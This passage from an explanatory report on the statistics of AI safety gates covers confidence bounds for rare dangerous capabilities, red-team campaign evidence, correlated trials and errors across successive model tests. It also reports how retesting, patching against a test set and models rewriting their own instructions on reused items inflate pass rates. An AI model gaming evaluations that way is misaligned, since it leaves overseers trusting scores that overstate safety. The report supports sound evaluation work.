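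The developer therefore has to specify both the danger threshold and the success rate of a model it would want to pass. A zero-tolerance test passes a model nine times out of ten only if the model's true rate is about one twenty-eighth of the threshold, or 0.18% here. The 181-trial plan passes a model that often at a true rate of about 1.35%, roughly a quarter of the threshold. Zero-tolerance tests have the same problem at lower thresholds. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that an event with a true rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of not occurring in the 299 trials that such a test requires for a 1% threshold. A power curve plots the chance of passing against every possible true rate, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive it for the exact test. A developer should publish this curve with its pass mark, because it shows both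 kinds of error.

For a quick calculation at other thresholds, the rule of three can be extended to tests with successes. For one, two, three and four successes, the 3 becomes 4.7, 6.3, 7.8 and 9.2 respectively. Dividing the relevant number by p0 gives a slightly cautious estimate of the trials needed. For a 1% threshold and four permitted successes, that is about 920 trials.

Expert grading makes these plans expensive. At three hours per transcript, 59 trials take 177 hours and 181 trials take 543. A developer could save grading time by running the 59-trial test and repeating it only if the model fails, but this raises false clearance to 9.5%. It would pass a model with a 1% failure rate 80% of the time. The 124-trial plan takes only six more trials than two runs of the 59-trial test, passes the same model 87% of the time, and keeps false clearance within 5%.

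An acceptance number above zero only makes sense for a claim about a rate. If the developer wants to claim that a model can't do something at all, one genuine success refutes the claim, however many trials are run. The acceptance number should also be zero if a single success would be a disaster. But when the threshold comes from a threat model with a limited number of attempts, the developer has already accepted that p may be above zero, so a few successes are compatible with passing. Staff should still examine each success, because a lucky guess and a reliable new method count the same, but the new method suggests that the true rate will soon be higher.

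### Calculating a bound from any count

A developer that finds two successes in 20 trials needs an upper bound for that result, whatever plan it started with. Clopper and Pearson published the exact method in 1934. The one-sided bound after k successes is the highest success probability p at which k or fewer successes would occur at least 5% of the time. For 20 trials, the bound is 28.3% after two successes and 34.4% after three.

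*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that the method works. The chance of k or fewer successes falls as p rises, so the true rate exceeds the bound only when the observed count is so low that, at the true rate, a count that low or lower had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Such counts occur in at most 5% of tests.

The bound and the acceptance number are two forms of the same rule, because a count is within the acceptance number when its exact bound is below the danger threshold. Four successes in 181 trials, for example, give a bound just under 5%. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) shows the link for zero successes, a special case of the exact test of p against p0. A developer should still publish the bound as well as the verdict, so that readers can apply a different threshold.

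#### Why the usual error bars fail

Many AI evaluations use a simpler method. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended calculating error bars from the central limit theorem, which implies that averages over many independent trials roughly follow a bell curve. For a success rate p̂ in n trials, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and a two-sided 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p̂. This advice was useful when many developers published scores without error bars. Miller justified the method for evaluations with many questions, and most of the paper's examples had thousands.

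The formula works poorly for a test of only 20 trials. If the model never succeeds, p̂ is zero, so the standard error is also zero and the upper bound is 0%, as it would be after a single failed attempt. With one success in 20, the one-sided upper bound is 13.0%, which is lower than the exact bound for no successes in 20. The lower end of the two-sided interval is −4.6%, an impossible success rate.

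The error can change the gate's decision. With 30 trials and a 10% threshold, the normal approximation puts the upper bound for one success at 8.7%, so the model passes. But a model with a true rate of exactly 10% gets one success or none, and so passes, in 18% of such tests. That is more than three times the 5% chance of false clearance that a developer might think the gate allowed.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods of calculating confidence intervals on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and generated 200 datasets from each for tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapping, which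 estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also fell short in small tests. It can't measure the uncertainty in a clean test, because if all 20 results are failures, every resample will also contain 20 failures.

The medical literature had already dealt with this problem. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) noted that the common approximate methods for calculating confidence intervals don't work when no adverse events have occurred, and that researchers often left out the interval.

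Bowyer and colleagues regard the Clopper-Pearson interval as too conservative, or wider than necessary. They recommend two alternatives, a Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval, an approximation whose width doesn't shrink to zero when no failures are observed. Their advice is reasonable for comparing ordinary benchmark scores, but less so for a safety gate. Their simulation measures accuracy averaged over success rates from 0 to 1, whereas a gate's error limit must hold at one particular rate, usually close to zero. Used as a one-sided 95% bound, the Wilson method would clear a model at a 10% threshold after 25 clean trials. A model exactly at the threshold would pass that test 7.2% of the time, which exceeds the developer's 5% limit. Clopper-Pearson keeps the error within the limit and requires 29 clean trials, only four more.

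*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) raises a different problem with the exact interval. If harm is rare, the interval's lower end stays at zero until the tester has drawn an enormous number of samples. This makes it hard to prove that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't affect a gate that presumes danger, which uses only the upper end. The paper also shows why a bound covers only the conditions of the test. A model sampled at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random its outputs are, produced no harmful outputs at one and four at the other.

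#### What a Bayesian interval adds

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. The prior is usually a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which is convenient because the update only involves addition. After k successes in n trials, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Given the prior and the data, the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the 95th percentile of this new distribution, which serves as an upper bound. People often wrongly interpret confidence bounds this way.

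The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all success rates as equally plausible. It gives the same upper bound as the exact method would with one more failed trial. After 20 trials with no successes, the bound is 13.3% instead of 13.9%, a difference that will rarely affect a decision.

Other priors can change the result considerably. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared several that statisticians regard as "noninformative", meaning they are supposed to have little influence on the result. With zero events in 20 trials, the bounds ranged from almost zero to 13.3%. The popular Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives about 9.0%. At a 10% danger threshold, a developer with 20 clean trials would pass the model under the Jeffreys prior but stop it under the uniform prior, which is also regarded as noninformative.

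Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use a prior based on real knowledge. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors give patients before a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. A prior centred on the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate was below 0.75%, lowers the limit to 0.11%.

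The argument is persuasive for contrast agents but applies poorly to AI models. A developer builds a new model to be more capable than its predecessor, so the predecessor's results are likely to make the new model look safer than it is. If the old model passed all of its 100 trials and the new one passes all of its 20, pooling them under a uniform prior gives an upper bound of 2.4% on the failure rate, but five-sixths of the evidence for that bound comes from the old model.

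Winkler and colleagues also warn that a high estimate isn't always a cautious one. Newborn screening for a rare disorder had produced about 13,000 correct negatives before the first positive result, which was for the daughter of one of the researchers. Using the rule of three to estimate the false-positive rate, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of that rate was lower and implied a 5.3% chance, so the supposedly conservative figure had made a serious illness look less likely.

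A developer could make this mistake with a monitor for dangerous behaviour. If the monitor has never raised a false alarm in testing, a developer who assumes the highest false-alarm rate compatible with that record will find its first real alert easier to dismiss. The developer should use upper bounds in the pass mark, where a high success rate counts against the model, and the whole range of plausible values in estimates that go into further calculations.

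### How far a clean result should change the odds

A confidence bound shows which success rates a test has ruled out, but not how strongly the result favours one plausible rate over another. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. The acceptable rate in Kaur's main examples is half the dangerous one, because safety reports most often claim an improvement of about that size. For a clean result in n trials, the ratio is

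Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ,

where p is the dangerous rate. Dividing 1 by this number gives the factor by which a clean result shifts the odds towards safety. The following factors, converted from Kaur's figures, are for a benchmark of 520 prompts.

| Dangerous rate, compared with half that rate | No harmful outputs | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 towards safety | 6.8 towards safety |
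| 0.5% | 3.7 towards safety | 1.8 towards safety |
| 0.1% | 1.30 towards safety | 1.54 towards danger |
| 0.01% | 1.03 towards safety | 1.95 towards danger |

A clean result loses almost all its value as harm becomes rarer. If a model counts as dangerous when 0.01% of its outputs are harmful, a model at that rate and one at half that rate would both very likely produce 520 harmless outputs, so this result hardly helps to tell them apart.

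At the same time, a single harmful output becomes more informative. Kaur calculates the crossing rate, at which a clean result and one harmful output are equally strong evidence. Below that rate, one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean result. When a rate is compared with half that rate, the crossing rate is about 0.69/n for a test of n trials, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and about 3.5% for 20 trials.

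Above the crossing rate, here about 0.13%, a clean result is stronger evidence than one harmful output. But the two results favor different models only when the dangerous rate is below about twice the crossing rate, or 0.27%. Above that, one harmful output in 520 trials also favors the safer model. At a dangerous rate of 1%, for example, the dangerous model would average 5.2 harmful outputs and the safer one 2.6, so a single harmful output is closer to what the safer model would produce. A clean result therefore outweighs an opposing harmful output only in the narrow band from 0.13% to 0.27%.

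Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest shift in the odds that one result can produce within a given testing budget. A developer can calculate the ceiling for a clean result before running the test. With 20 trials, a clean result can shift the odds tenfold only if the dangerous rate is about 20% or more. Even with 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't double the odds if the dangerous rate is below about 0.0014%. Relabelling or combining the recorded results afterwards doesn't raise the ceiling. A scoring rule that counts borderline outputs as harmful can help, but only because it makes the event being counted more common, and the developer then has to show that the borderline outputs matter.

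#### What the comparison assumes

Setting the alternative at half the dangerous rate strongly affects these numbers. After 299 clean trials, a developer can state with 95% confidence that p is below 1%. The result shifts the odds against a 1% rate by a factor of 20 if the alternative is a model that never succeeds, but only by a factor of 4.5 if the alternative is a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time. A developer who began with even odds between 1% and 0.5% should still give the dangerous rate an 18% chance after the model passes. The test's 5% limit on false clearance does not depend on the alternative.

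Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes many more prompts than showing that one model's harm rate is below a limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model, according to Kaur. Showing that one model's rate is below 1% can take as few as 299. Gates usually require only evidence that a model's rate is below a limit, so a developer can waste a large budget by designing its test to compare two models.

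Kaur's formulas also assume roughly independent trials, a fixed scoring rule and a limit on the number of trials. Kaur leaves open whether attacks that adapt to the model's responses could escape the limit in the rare-harm range.

For rare harms, one harmful output can at most double the odds under the half-rate comparison. That understates the output's importance if the question is whether the model has the capability at all. If a testing procedure would wrongly report such an output 1% of the time when the model lacks the capability, a reproduced success shifts the odds a hundredfold. A clean result barely shifts them, because a capable model that rarely succeeds would probably produce one too.

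#### Better tests instead of more prompts

The same formula applies to any testing procedure if one replaces the two harm rates with the chances that the procedure draws out harm from a dangerous model (q₁) and from an acceptable one (q₀). A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). The most useful procedure for the developer nearly always draws out harm from a dangerous model and seldom does so from an acceptable one.

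Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign with a 90% chance of finding harm in a dangerous model (q₁) and a 10% chance in an acceptable one (q₀). If the campaign finds nothing, the odds shift ninefold towards safety, and two such campaigns shift them 81-fold. If the dangerous model produces harm on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%, a ninefold shift takes about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harm.

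A high success rate against dangerous models isn't enough. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 85%, each clean campaign shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five of them together shift the odds less than one of the better campaigns does. If the two rates are equal, a clean campaign doesn't shift the odds at all. Kaur therefore objects to judging a red team by its attack success rate alone.

To estimate q₁, the developer needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. It also needs an acceptable model to estimate q₀. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed against them.

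These control runs have the same small-sample problem. If the campaign succeeds in nine of ten runs against the dangerous model and one of ten against the acceptable one, the estimates of q₁ and q₀ are 90% and 10%, as in Kaur's example. But the exact 95% lower bound for q₁ is 61%, and the upper bound for q₀ is 39%. At those bounds, a clean campaign shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5 instead of nine.

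Using the worst plausible value for both rates is too conservative because, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining bounds of this kind compounds their pessimism. Even so, a developer that claims a ninefold shift after ten runs on each control is relying on very imprecise estimates. The developer can reuse control results for later models as long as the procedure and the threat stay the same, so adding control runs is more practical than testing thousands of new prompts at every gate.

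## Counting how much independent evidence the trials contain

The calculations so far assume that every trial is independent and has the same success rate, which is rarely true. A developer with ten practice networks might let the model attack each one 20 times. If all 200 attempts fail, the exact method gives an upper bound of 1.5%. But if the model lacks a skill needed for one network, all 20 attempts there will probably fail, and the last 19 add little evidence.

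### Attempts, tasks and people

Results vary between attempts at the same task because a model's output is partly random. They also vary between tasks because some are harder for the model than others. In studies that involve people, results also depend on participants' skill and graders' strictness. The claim a developer wants to make determines how much of this variation it must account for.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from NIST, the US standards institute. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because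 generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals.

The 1.5% figure is a valid upper bound on the model's average success rate against the ten networks, but not against networks in general. A gate nearly always needs the more general bound, because attackers choose their own targets. That bound has to account for variation between tasks as well as between attempts. It also depends on the ten networks being a random sample of possible targets, so it fails if they are unrepresentative.

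A claim about what novices can do with a model's help must account for variation between people too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet, on five tasks. Because the same person attempted several tasks, the analysis included a term for each participant's skill. Recruiting more participants would give a more precise estimate of how results vary between people, but the study would still cover only five tasks.

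Graders create a similar problem. If one expert marks all 200 transcripts and doesn't recognise a certain kind of success, the same mistake can affect every result. In *LearnLM* (2024), a study of AI tutoring, each expert assessed each system several times, so the researchers used a statistical model that accounted for the repeated assessments to avoid overstating their certainty. Automated graders need checking too. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on AI judges' raw scores, which it describes as common practice.

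### The design effect

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information from repeated attempts with the design effect. If a test has m attempts at each task,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

effective sample size = number of trials / design effect.

Here ρ is the within-task correlation, the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 0, a second attempt at the same task is as informative as an attempt at a new one. If ρ is 1, the model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, so repeating the task adds no information.

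The formula follows from Miller's division of the variance into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to randomness in the answers. More attempts per question reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes ρ one-third. Six attempts per question then cut the variance of the average score by five-ninths, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

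For ten tasks with 20 attempts each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 200 trials therefore provide as much evidence as about 30 independent ones, and a clean result puts an upper bound of about 9.5% on the success rate instead of 1.5%. Even with unlimited attempts per task, ten tasks would be equivalent to only about 33 independent trials (10/0.3), and the bound would never fall below 8.6%.

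The following illustrative bounds are for 200 trials with no successes.

| Tasks × attempts per task | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 50 × 4 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| 20 × 10 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 11.6% |
| 10 × 20 | 4.3% | 9.5% | 21.5% |

These figures are approximations because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the chance of a clean test depends on the whole distribution of success rates across tasks. Suppose the model has a 37% chance of success per attempt on 26% of networks and no chance on the rest. Its ρ is 0.3 and its average success rate is 9.5%. It would produce a clean test about 5% of the time, so the approximation is accurate here. Almost all of those clean tests would occur because the model couldn't break into any of the ten networks sampled.

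If the success rates instead follow a beta distribution with the same ρ, the bound is 5.1%. The 9.5% figure is close to the worst case for a ρ of 0.3, so a developer that is confident about ρ can use 9.5% as a cautious bound.

### Where the correlation comes from

A developer can't estimate ρ from a test in which every trial fails, because the results don't vary within or between tasks. The developer has to assume a value or take one from earlier models, and that value can decide whether the model passes. With a 10% danger threshold, the model that failed all 200 attacks passes only if ρ is below about 0.32.

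Tests in which models sometimes succeed give some idea of plausible values of ρ. Miller reports results for MGSM, a set of school mathematics questions, each translated into several languages. Allowing for the correlation between versions of the same question made the standard error 1.88 times as large. With 2,500 questions in 250 groups, this implies a ρ of about 0.28, so the whole set provides about as much information as 700 independent questions.

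The correlation can be much higher for agents. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. The paper describes this pattern as common in agent evaluations.

An earlier model's ρ is an imperfect guide to its successor's, though. When a model can do only a small share of the tasks, ρ is roughly its success rate on the tasks it can do. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts at a few tasks, its ρ is about 0.05. If its successor succeeds in 60% of attempts at the same tasks, ρ rises to about 0.6. A developer that reuses the old value will overestimate how much independent evidence the new test contains.

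The safest option is to count each task as one trial, however many attempts it included. Ten clean tasks then give a bound of 25.9%, which holds for any value of ρ as long as the tasks are independent draws. Variants of one task should count as a single task, since ten networks that all depend on the same software flaw may provide little more evidence than one.

### What repeated sampling found

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) examined how much testers can miss when they try each prompt only a few times. A "failure" here means that the model gave a harmful or otherwise faulty response.

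An initial calibration sampled one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, 100 times per prompt at each temperature setting. About 5.5% of responses failed even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make output nearly deterministic. The failure rate rose to about 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

The main experiment compared GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Broadwater drew five prompts from each detailed risk category of AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, or about 225 in total. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature 0, to imitate an ordinary benchmark. On average, 14.4% of responses failed. Three models had failure rates of roughly 7% to 11%, and the fourth failed 31.9% of the time. But 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three samples, and even the worst model had no failures on about two-thirds of its prompts.

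The models then answered the same prompts 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Many prompts that had looked safe occasionally produced failures. On some of them, a model alternated between refusing and complying even though the settings were the same. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after about 20 to 50 samples. Models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in their failure rates, and some changed places in the ranking.

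Broadwater doesn't report how many of the clean pairs later failed, but the first round allows a rough estimate. If failures had been independent with a common rate of 14.4%, 63% of pairs would have been clean, but 81.7% were. A beta distribution fitted to the 14.4% failure rate and the 81.7% clean rate has a ρ of about 0.8, which includes differences between the models. Three samples of a prompt therefore gave little more evidence about prompts in general than one would have. Under the same fit, about one in eight of the clean pairs would fail at least once in 100 further samples, though that estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

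The paper also concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates the failure rate, and describes the estimated rate as rising with the number of samples, but both claims need qualifying. The average failure rate in three samples is an unbiased, though imprecise, estimate of the true rate. Taking more samples raises the chance of seeing at least one failure, but does not raise the estimated rate on average. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will show no failures in 86% of three-sample tests but in fewer than 1% of 100-sample tests.

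For the same reason, the share of prompts that ever failed is comparable across temperatures only if each prompt was sampled the same number of times. With the 20 samples taken at temperature 0.8, a prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of showing no failures. Taking more samples gives a better picture of each of the 225 prompts but adds no new prompts.

### Clustered errors and hierarchical models

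When a test produces some successes, the developer can estimate the correlation instead of assuming it. A simple way is to average the results of the attempts at each task and treat each average as one observation. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) does this when it compares full evaluations of 2,000 trials with versions that stopped early.

Clustered standard errors do the same job when the groups are more complicated. For each pair of results in the same group, the method multiplies their deviations from the overall average and adds the product to the ordinary variance calculation. If results in a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the ordinary one. Reaching the precision implied by the ordinary standard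 error would have taken roughly nine times as many questions.

But clustered standard errors, like ordinary ones, are zero after a test with no failures. They also become unreliable when there are only a few groups, as in a gate with ten expensive tasks.

A hierarchical model gives each task its own success rate and treats these rates as draws from a shared distribution, which it estimates at the same time. The estimate for a task with few attempts relies partly on data from the other tasks, which moves it towards the group average. This is called partial pooling. The model can also include levels for subject areas, participants or graders.

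The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns that conventional methods can under- or overestimate capabilities because they don't track uncertainty across these levels. Luettgau and colleagues at the institute designed HiBayES to address this. In their GAIA test, a beta-binomial model, which lets each task have its own success rate, accounted for the results better than a binomial model without that variation. They recommend the beta-binomial model for agent evaluations.

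Their coding and reasoning example shows another benefit of the hierarchical model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all the questions is about 78%, close to the reasoning score, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance halfway between the two scores. A safety test with many easy-to-run tasks and a few realistic ones could be distorted in the same way, so the developer should use its threat model to decide how much weight each kind of task gets.

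HiBayES is meant to work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, but in a clean test the prior determines much of the result. The prior on task-to-task spread in the GAIA model implies a median ρ of about 0.13, before other terms in the model add to it. With 11,650 observations, including many successes and failures, the data could easily outweigh that assumption, but 200 results that were all failures could not. A developer that uses a hierarchical model for a clean test should therefore publish its prior for ρ and show how the bound changes under higher values.

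NIST applied similar statistical models to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. One group of AI models scored roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which uses word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. The group answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but its performance varied more from one table question to another. Repeating questions would therefore be less useful for the tables than for the fallacies, even though the average scores were about the same. NIST also found that question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models, so a developer can't rely on such labels to judge how varied its tasks are.

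### Splitting a fixed budget

If tasks cost nothing to prepare, the developer should use as many different tasks as possible and attempt each one once. Real tasks take time to build and check, so some repetition is worthwhile. The number of attempts per task that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget is

m = √[(cost of a new task / cost of an attempt) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

The cost of an attempt should include grading. Suppose building a task costs as much as 20 attempts and ρ is 0.3. The formula then gives about seven as the best number of attempts per task. Ten tasks with 20 attempts each cost as much as 400 attempts and provide about as much evidence as 30 independent trials. Fifteen tasks with six attempts each cost as much as 390 attempts and provide as much evidence as 36 independent trials. This lowers the bound for a clean result from 9.5% to 8.0% with fewer than half as many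 attempts. If ρ is 0.8, the best number of attempts per task falls to about two.

The developer may also need to divide trials between groups of tasks, such as network intrusion and malware. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, gives the standard rule, which makes the number of trials in each group proportional to

weight of the group in the claim × standard deviation of its results / √(cost per trial).

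If two groups differ only in cost and one costs four times as much per trial, the more expensive group should get half as many trials. If a test will probably find no failures, the developer can't estimate standard deviations from its results and should assume they are equal across groups unless earlier models suggest otherwise. Ignoring the threat model's weights when allocating trials wastes evidence. For example, if the weights are nine to one but the developer splits 200 independent trials equally between the two groups, reweighting the results leaves an effective sample size of about 122.

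More attempts per task are justified when the threat is an attacker who can keep trying against one target. The developer should then treat the whole series of attempts as one trial, as with the campaigns described earlier, and still test many targets. It should also attempt at least some tasks more than once at every gate, because it can't estimate ρ for the next model from a single attempt per task.

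## How errors and bias build up across stages

A developer that tests three models in succession has three chances to make each kind of mistake. In an example series, the danger threshold is 5% at every stage and the models' true success rates are 0.5%, 2% and 8%, so the first two models are acceptable and the third is dangerous. A model passes only if it has no successes, and the series ends when a model doesn't pass.

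With 20 trials at each stage, the first model passes 90% of the time and the second 67%, so the developer reaches the third model in 60% of series. False alarms end the other 40%. If the developer reaches the third model, that model passes 19% of the time.

Running 60 trials at each stage cuts that 19% to 0.7%. But the 2% model now averages 1.2 successes per test and has none in only 30% of tests, so false alarms end 78% of series before the developer reaches the dangerous model. Every model is more likely to fail the larger test because the acceptance number is still zero. The plans with 181 and 311 trials avoid this by allowing four and nine successes.

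| Trials per stage | Successes allowed | Series ended by a false alarm | Series that stop at the dangerous model | Series that clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| 60 | 0 | 78% | 22% | 0.15% |
| 181 | 4 | 30% | 70% | 0.06% |
| 311 | 9 | 10% | 90% | 0.01% |

The last three plans are almost equally good at stopping the dangerous model, but they differ in how often they stop the two acceptable ones. A developer whose gate stops acceptable models in 78% of series will probably start overriding it, and the 0.7% rate of clearing the dangerous model will then no longer apply. The 311-trial plan needs 933 trials for the whole series, though, compared with 180 for the 60-trial plan.

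### Why false clearances do not accumulate

If success rates never fall from one stage to the next and the first failed test ends the series, the chance of ever clearing a dangerous model is no higher than the limit for a single stage, however many stages there are. False clearances therefore do not build up across stages as false alarms do. With ten tests that each allow a 5% chance of false clearance, the overall chance is at most 5%, not the 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) chance of at least one error in ten independent tests.

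The proof is short. Call the first dangerous model in the series model j. Every model before it is acceptable, so passing one of those isn't a false clearance. The developer tests the models after it only if model j has passed. Any false clearance in the series therefore requires model j to pass its own test:

P(any false clearance) ≤ P(model j passes) ≤ α,

where α is the limit on false clearance at one stage, here 5%. If no model in the series is dangerous, there is nothing to clear falsely.

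Statisticians call this fixed-sequence testing, and *Controlling Familywise Error When Rejecting at Most One Null Hypothesis* (2017) traces the standard procedure to papers from 1995 and 1999. *Learn then Test* (2021), which concerns the calibration of predictive algorithms, uses it to avoid any correction for multiple tests. The drawback is that testing must stop at the first hypothesis that the data fail to reject, as *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) explains. For a safety gate, that is the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

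Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, prove the result for a developer choosing among updated versions of a model. They also observe that success rates don't have to rise with each model. The proof above never uses that assumption, so the limit still holds if the fourth model is safer than the third.

When success rates rise from one model to the next, a lucky pass is easier to discover. If passing requires no successes in 20 trials, a model with an 8% success rate passes 19% of the time, but a successor with a 20% rate passes only 1.2% of the time. The next gate will probably expose the problem, although by then the developer may have been using the 8% model for months.

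The proof requires the 5% limit to hold at each stage, given everything that happened earlier. A developer can choose the size of its next model based on earlier results, as long as it finalizes the model before testing it and uses fresh trials. It can't save money by running looser tests on the early models, unless it already knows they are acceptable, because it doesn't know which stage will produce the first dangerous model.

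The limit also covers only one series. If ten developers each run their own series at 5%, and each eventually builds a dangerous model, the chance that at least one of those models passes can be as high as 40%. To keep that chance within 5% across the industry, a regulator would need to set each developer's limit at about 0.5%.

False alarms have no such protection, because every acceptable model has to pass. If five successive models each have a true rate of 1%, all five pass a 59-trial test that allows no successes only 5% of the time. With 181 trials and four successes allowed, they all pass 83% of the time. For a 90% chance that five acceptable models get through, each test must pass an acceptable model about 98% of the time. The choice of trials and acceptance number should therefore depend on how many stages are planned, but the limit on false clearance can stay the same.

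### What breaks the guarantee

The condition developers can most easily violate is that a failed test ends the series. A developer that has spent heavily on a model will seldom abandon the line after one bad result, and it may test the next model under the same rule. If ten dangerous models in a row each have a 5% chance of passing, the 40% figure for at least one passing becomes correct.

*False Discovery Rate Control in Ordered Sequential Testing* (2026) studies procedures that continue after a failure. They control the false discovery rate, which for a gate would be the expected share of cleared models that are dangerous. At a limit of 5%, a developer that clears 20 models could expect up to one to be dangerous. That may be tolerable when screening chemical compounds, but not when one dangerous release could be a catastrophe. The theory also assumes the number of tests is fixed in advance,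 but a developer doesn't know how many models it will build.

If the developer adds safeguards after a failed capability test and tests those instead, it begins a new series with its own error limit.

#### Retesting until a pass

A developer may also retest the same model and accept the first pass. The model with an 8% success rate passes a clean 20-trial test 19% of the time, but it has a 47% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. Even with a properly sized test of 59 clean trials, allowing three tries raises the chance of falsely clearing a model exactly at the 5% threshold from 4.8% to 13.9%.

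The developer can plan for retries if it sets their number beforehand. Allowing up to three attempts within a total limit of 5% takes about 80 clean trials per attempt instead of 59. Stopping to check results partway through a single test requires other methods, which a later section covers.

Some retests are justified, such as when a broken tool kept a model from making proper attempts. But looking for faults only after a failed test biases the results toward passing. Suppose staff void 30% of failed tests but never question a pass. The 8% model's chance of eventually passing the 20-trial test rises from 19% to 25%, even though each decision to void a test may have seemed reasonable. Staff should decide what counts as a fault before testing and check passed tests as carefully as failed ones.

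Testing several versions of a model raises the chance that a harmful one passes, just as testing one version several times does. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a developer with 100 candidate updates, all slightly worse than the permitted limit. Each candidate had only about a 3.6% chance of passing on its own, but when the developer tested every candidate at the 5% level and released any that passed, it released a harmful one in 97.5% of simulations. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced that rate to 3.0%. The simulation treated the candidates as independent. Checkpoints from one training run resemble one another, so real searches would probably inflate the error less.

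#### Patching against the test set

Fixing the model is a more constructive response to a failed test. But if staff use the test to decide what to fix, it can no longer show whether the fix worked.

In the extreme case, a model always succeeds at 8% of dangerous tasks and never at the others. The developer tests it on 20 tasks, finds one or two successes, and trains the model to refuse those particular tasks. The model now passes the same 20-task test every time, while its success rate on new tasks is still almost 8%. The chance of false clearance has risen from 19% to 100%. A patch that generalises would also lower the success rate on new tasks, but the developer can't tell whether a patch generalises by rerunning the old ones.

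Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured a milder version of this effect. They had language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of test items. They used a separate set of 600 items to measure how well the final instructions worked. The models sorted questions and bank-customer queries into categories and solved school mathematics problems.

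When the loop reused the same 16 items, its final score exceeded the true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The problem was worst when the starting instructions already worked well and left little to improve. In those cases, loops with 16 items showed gains of 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, while true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second.

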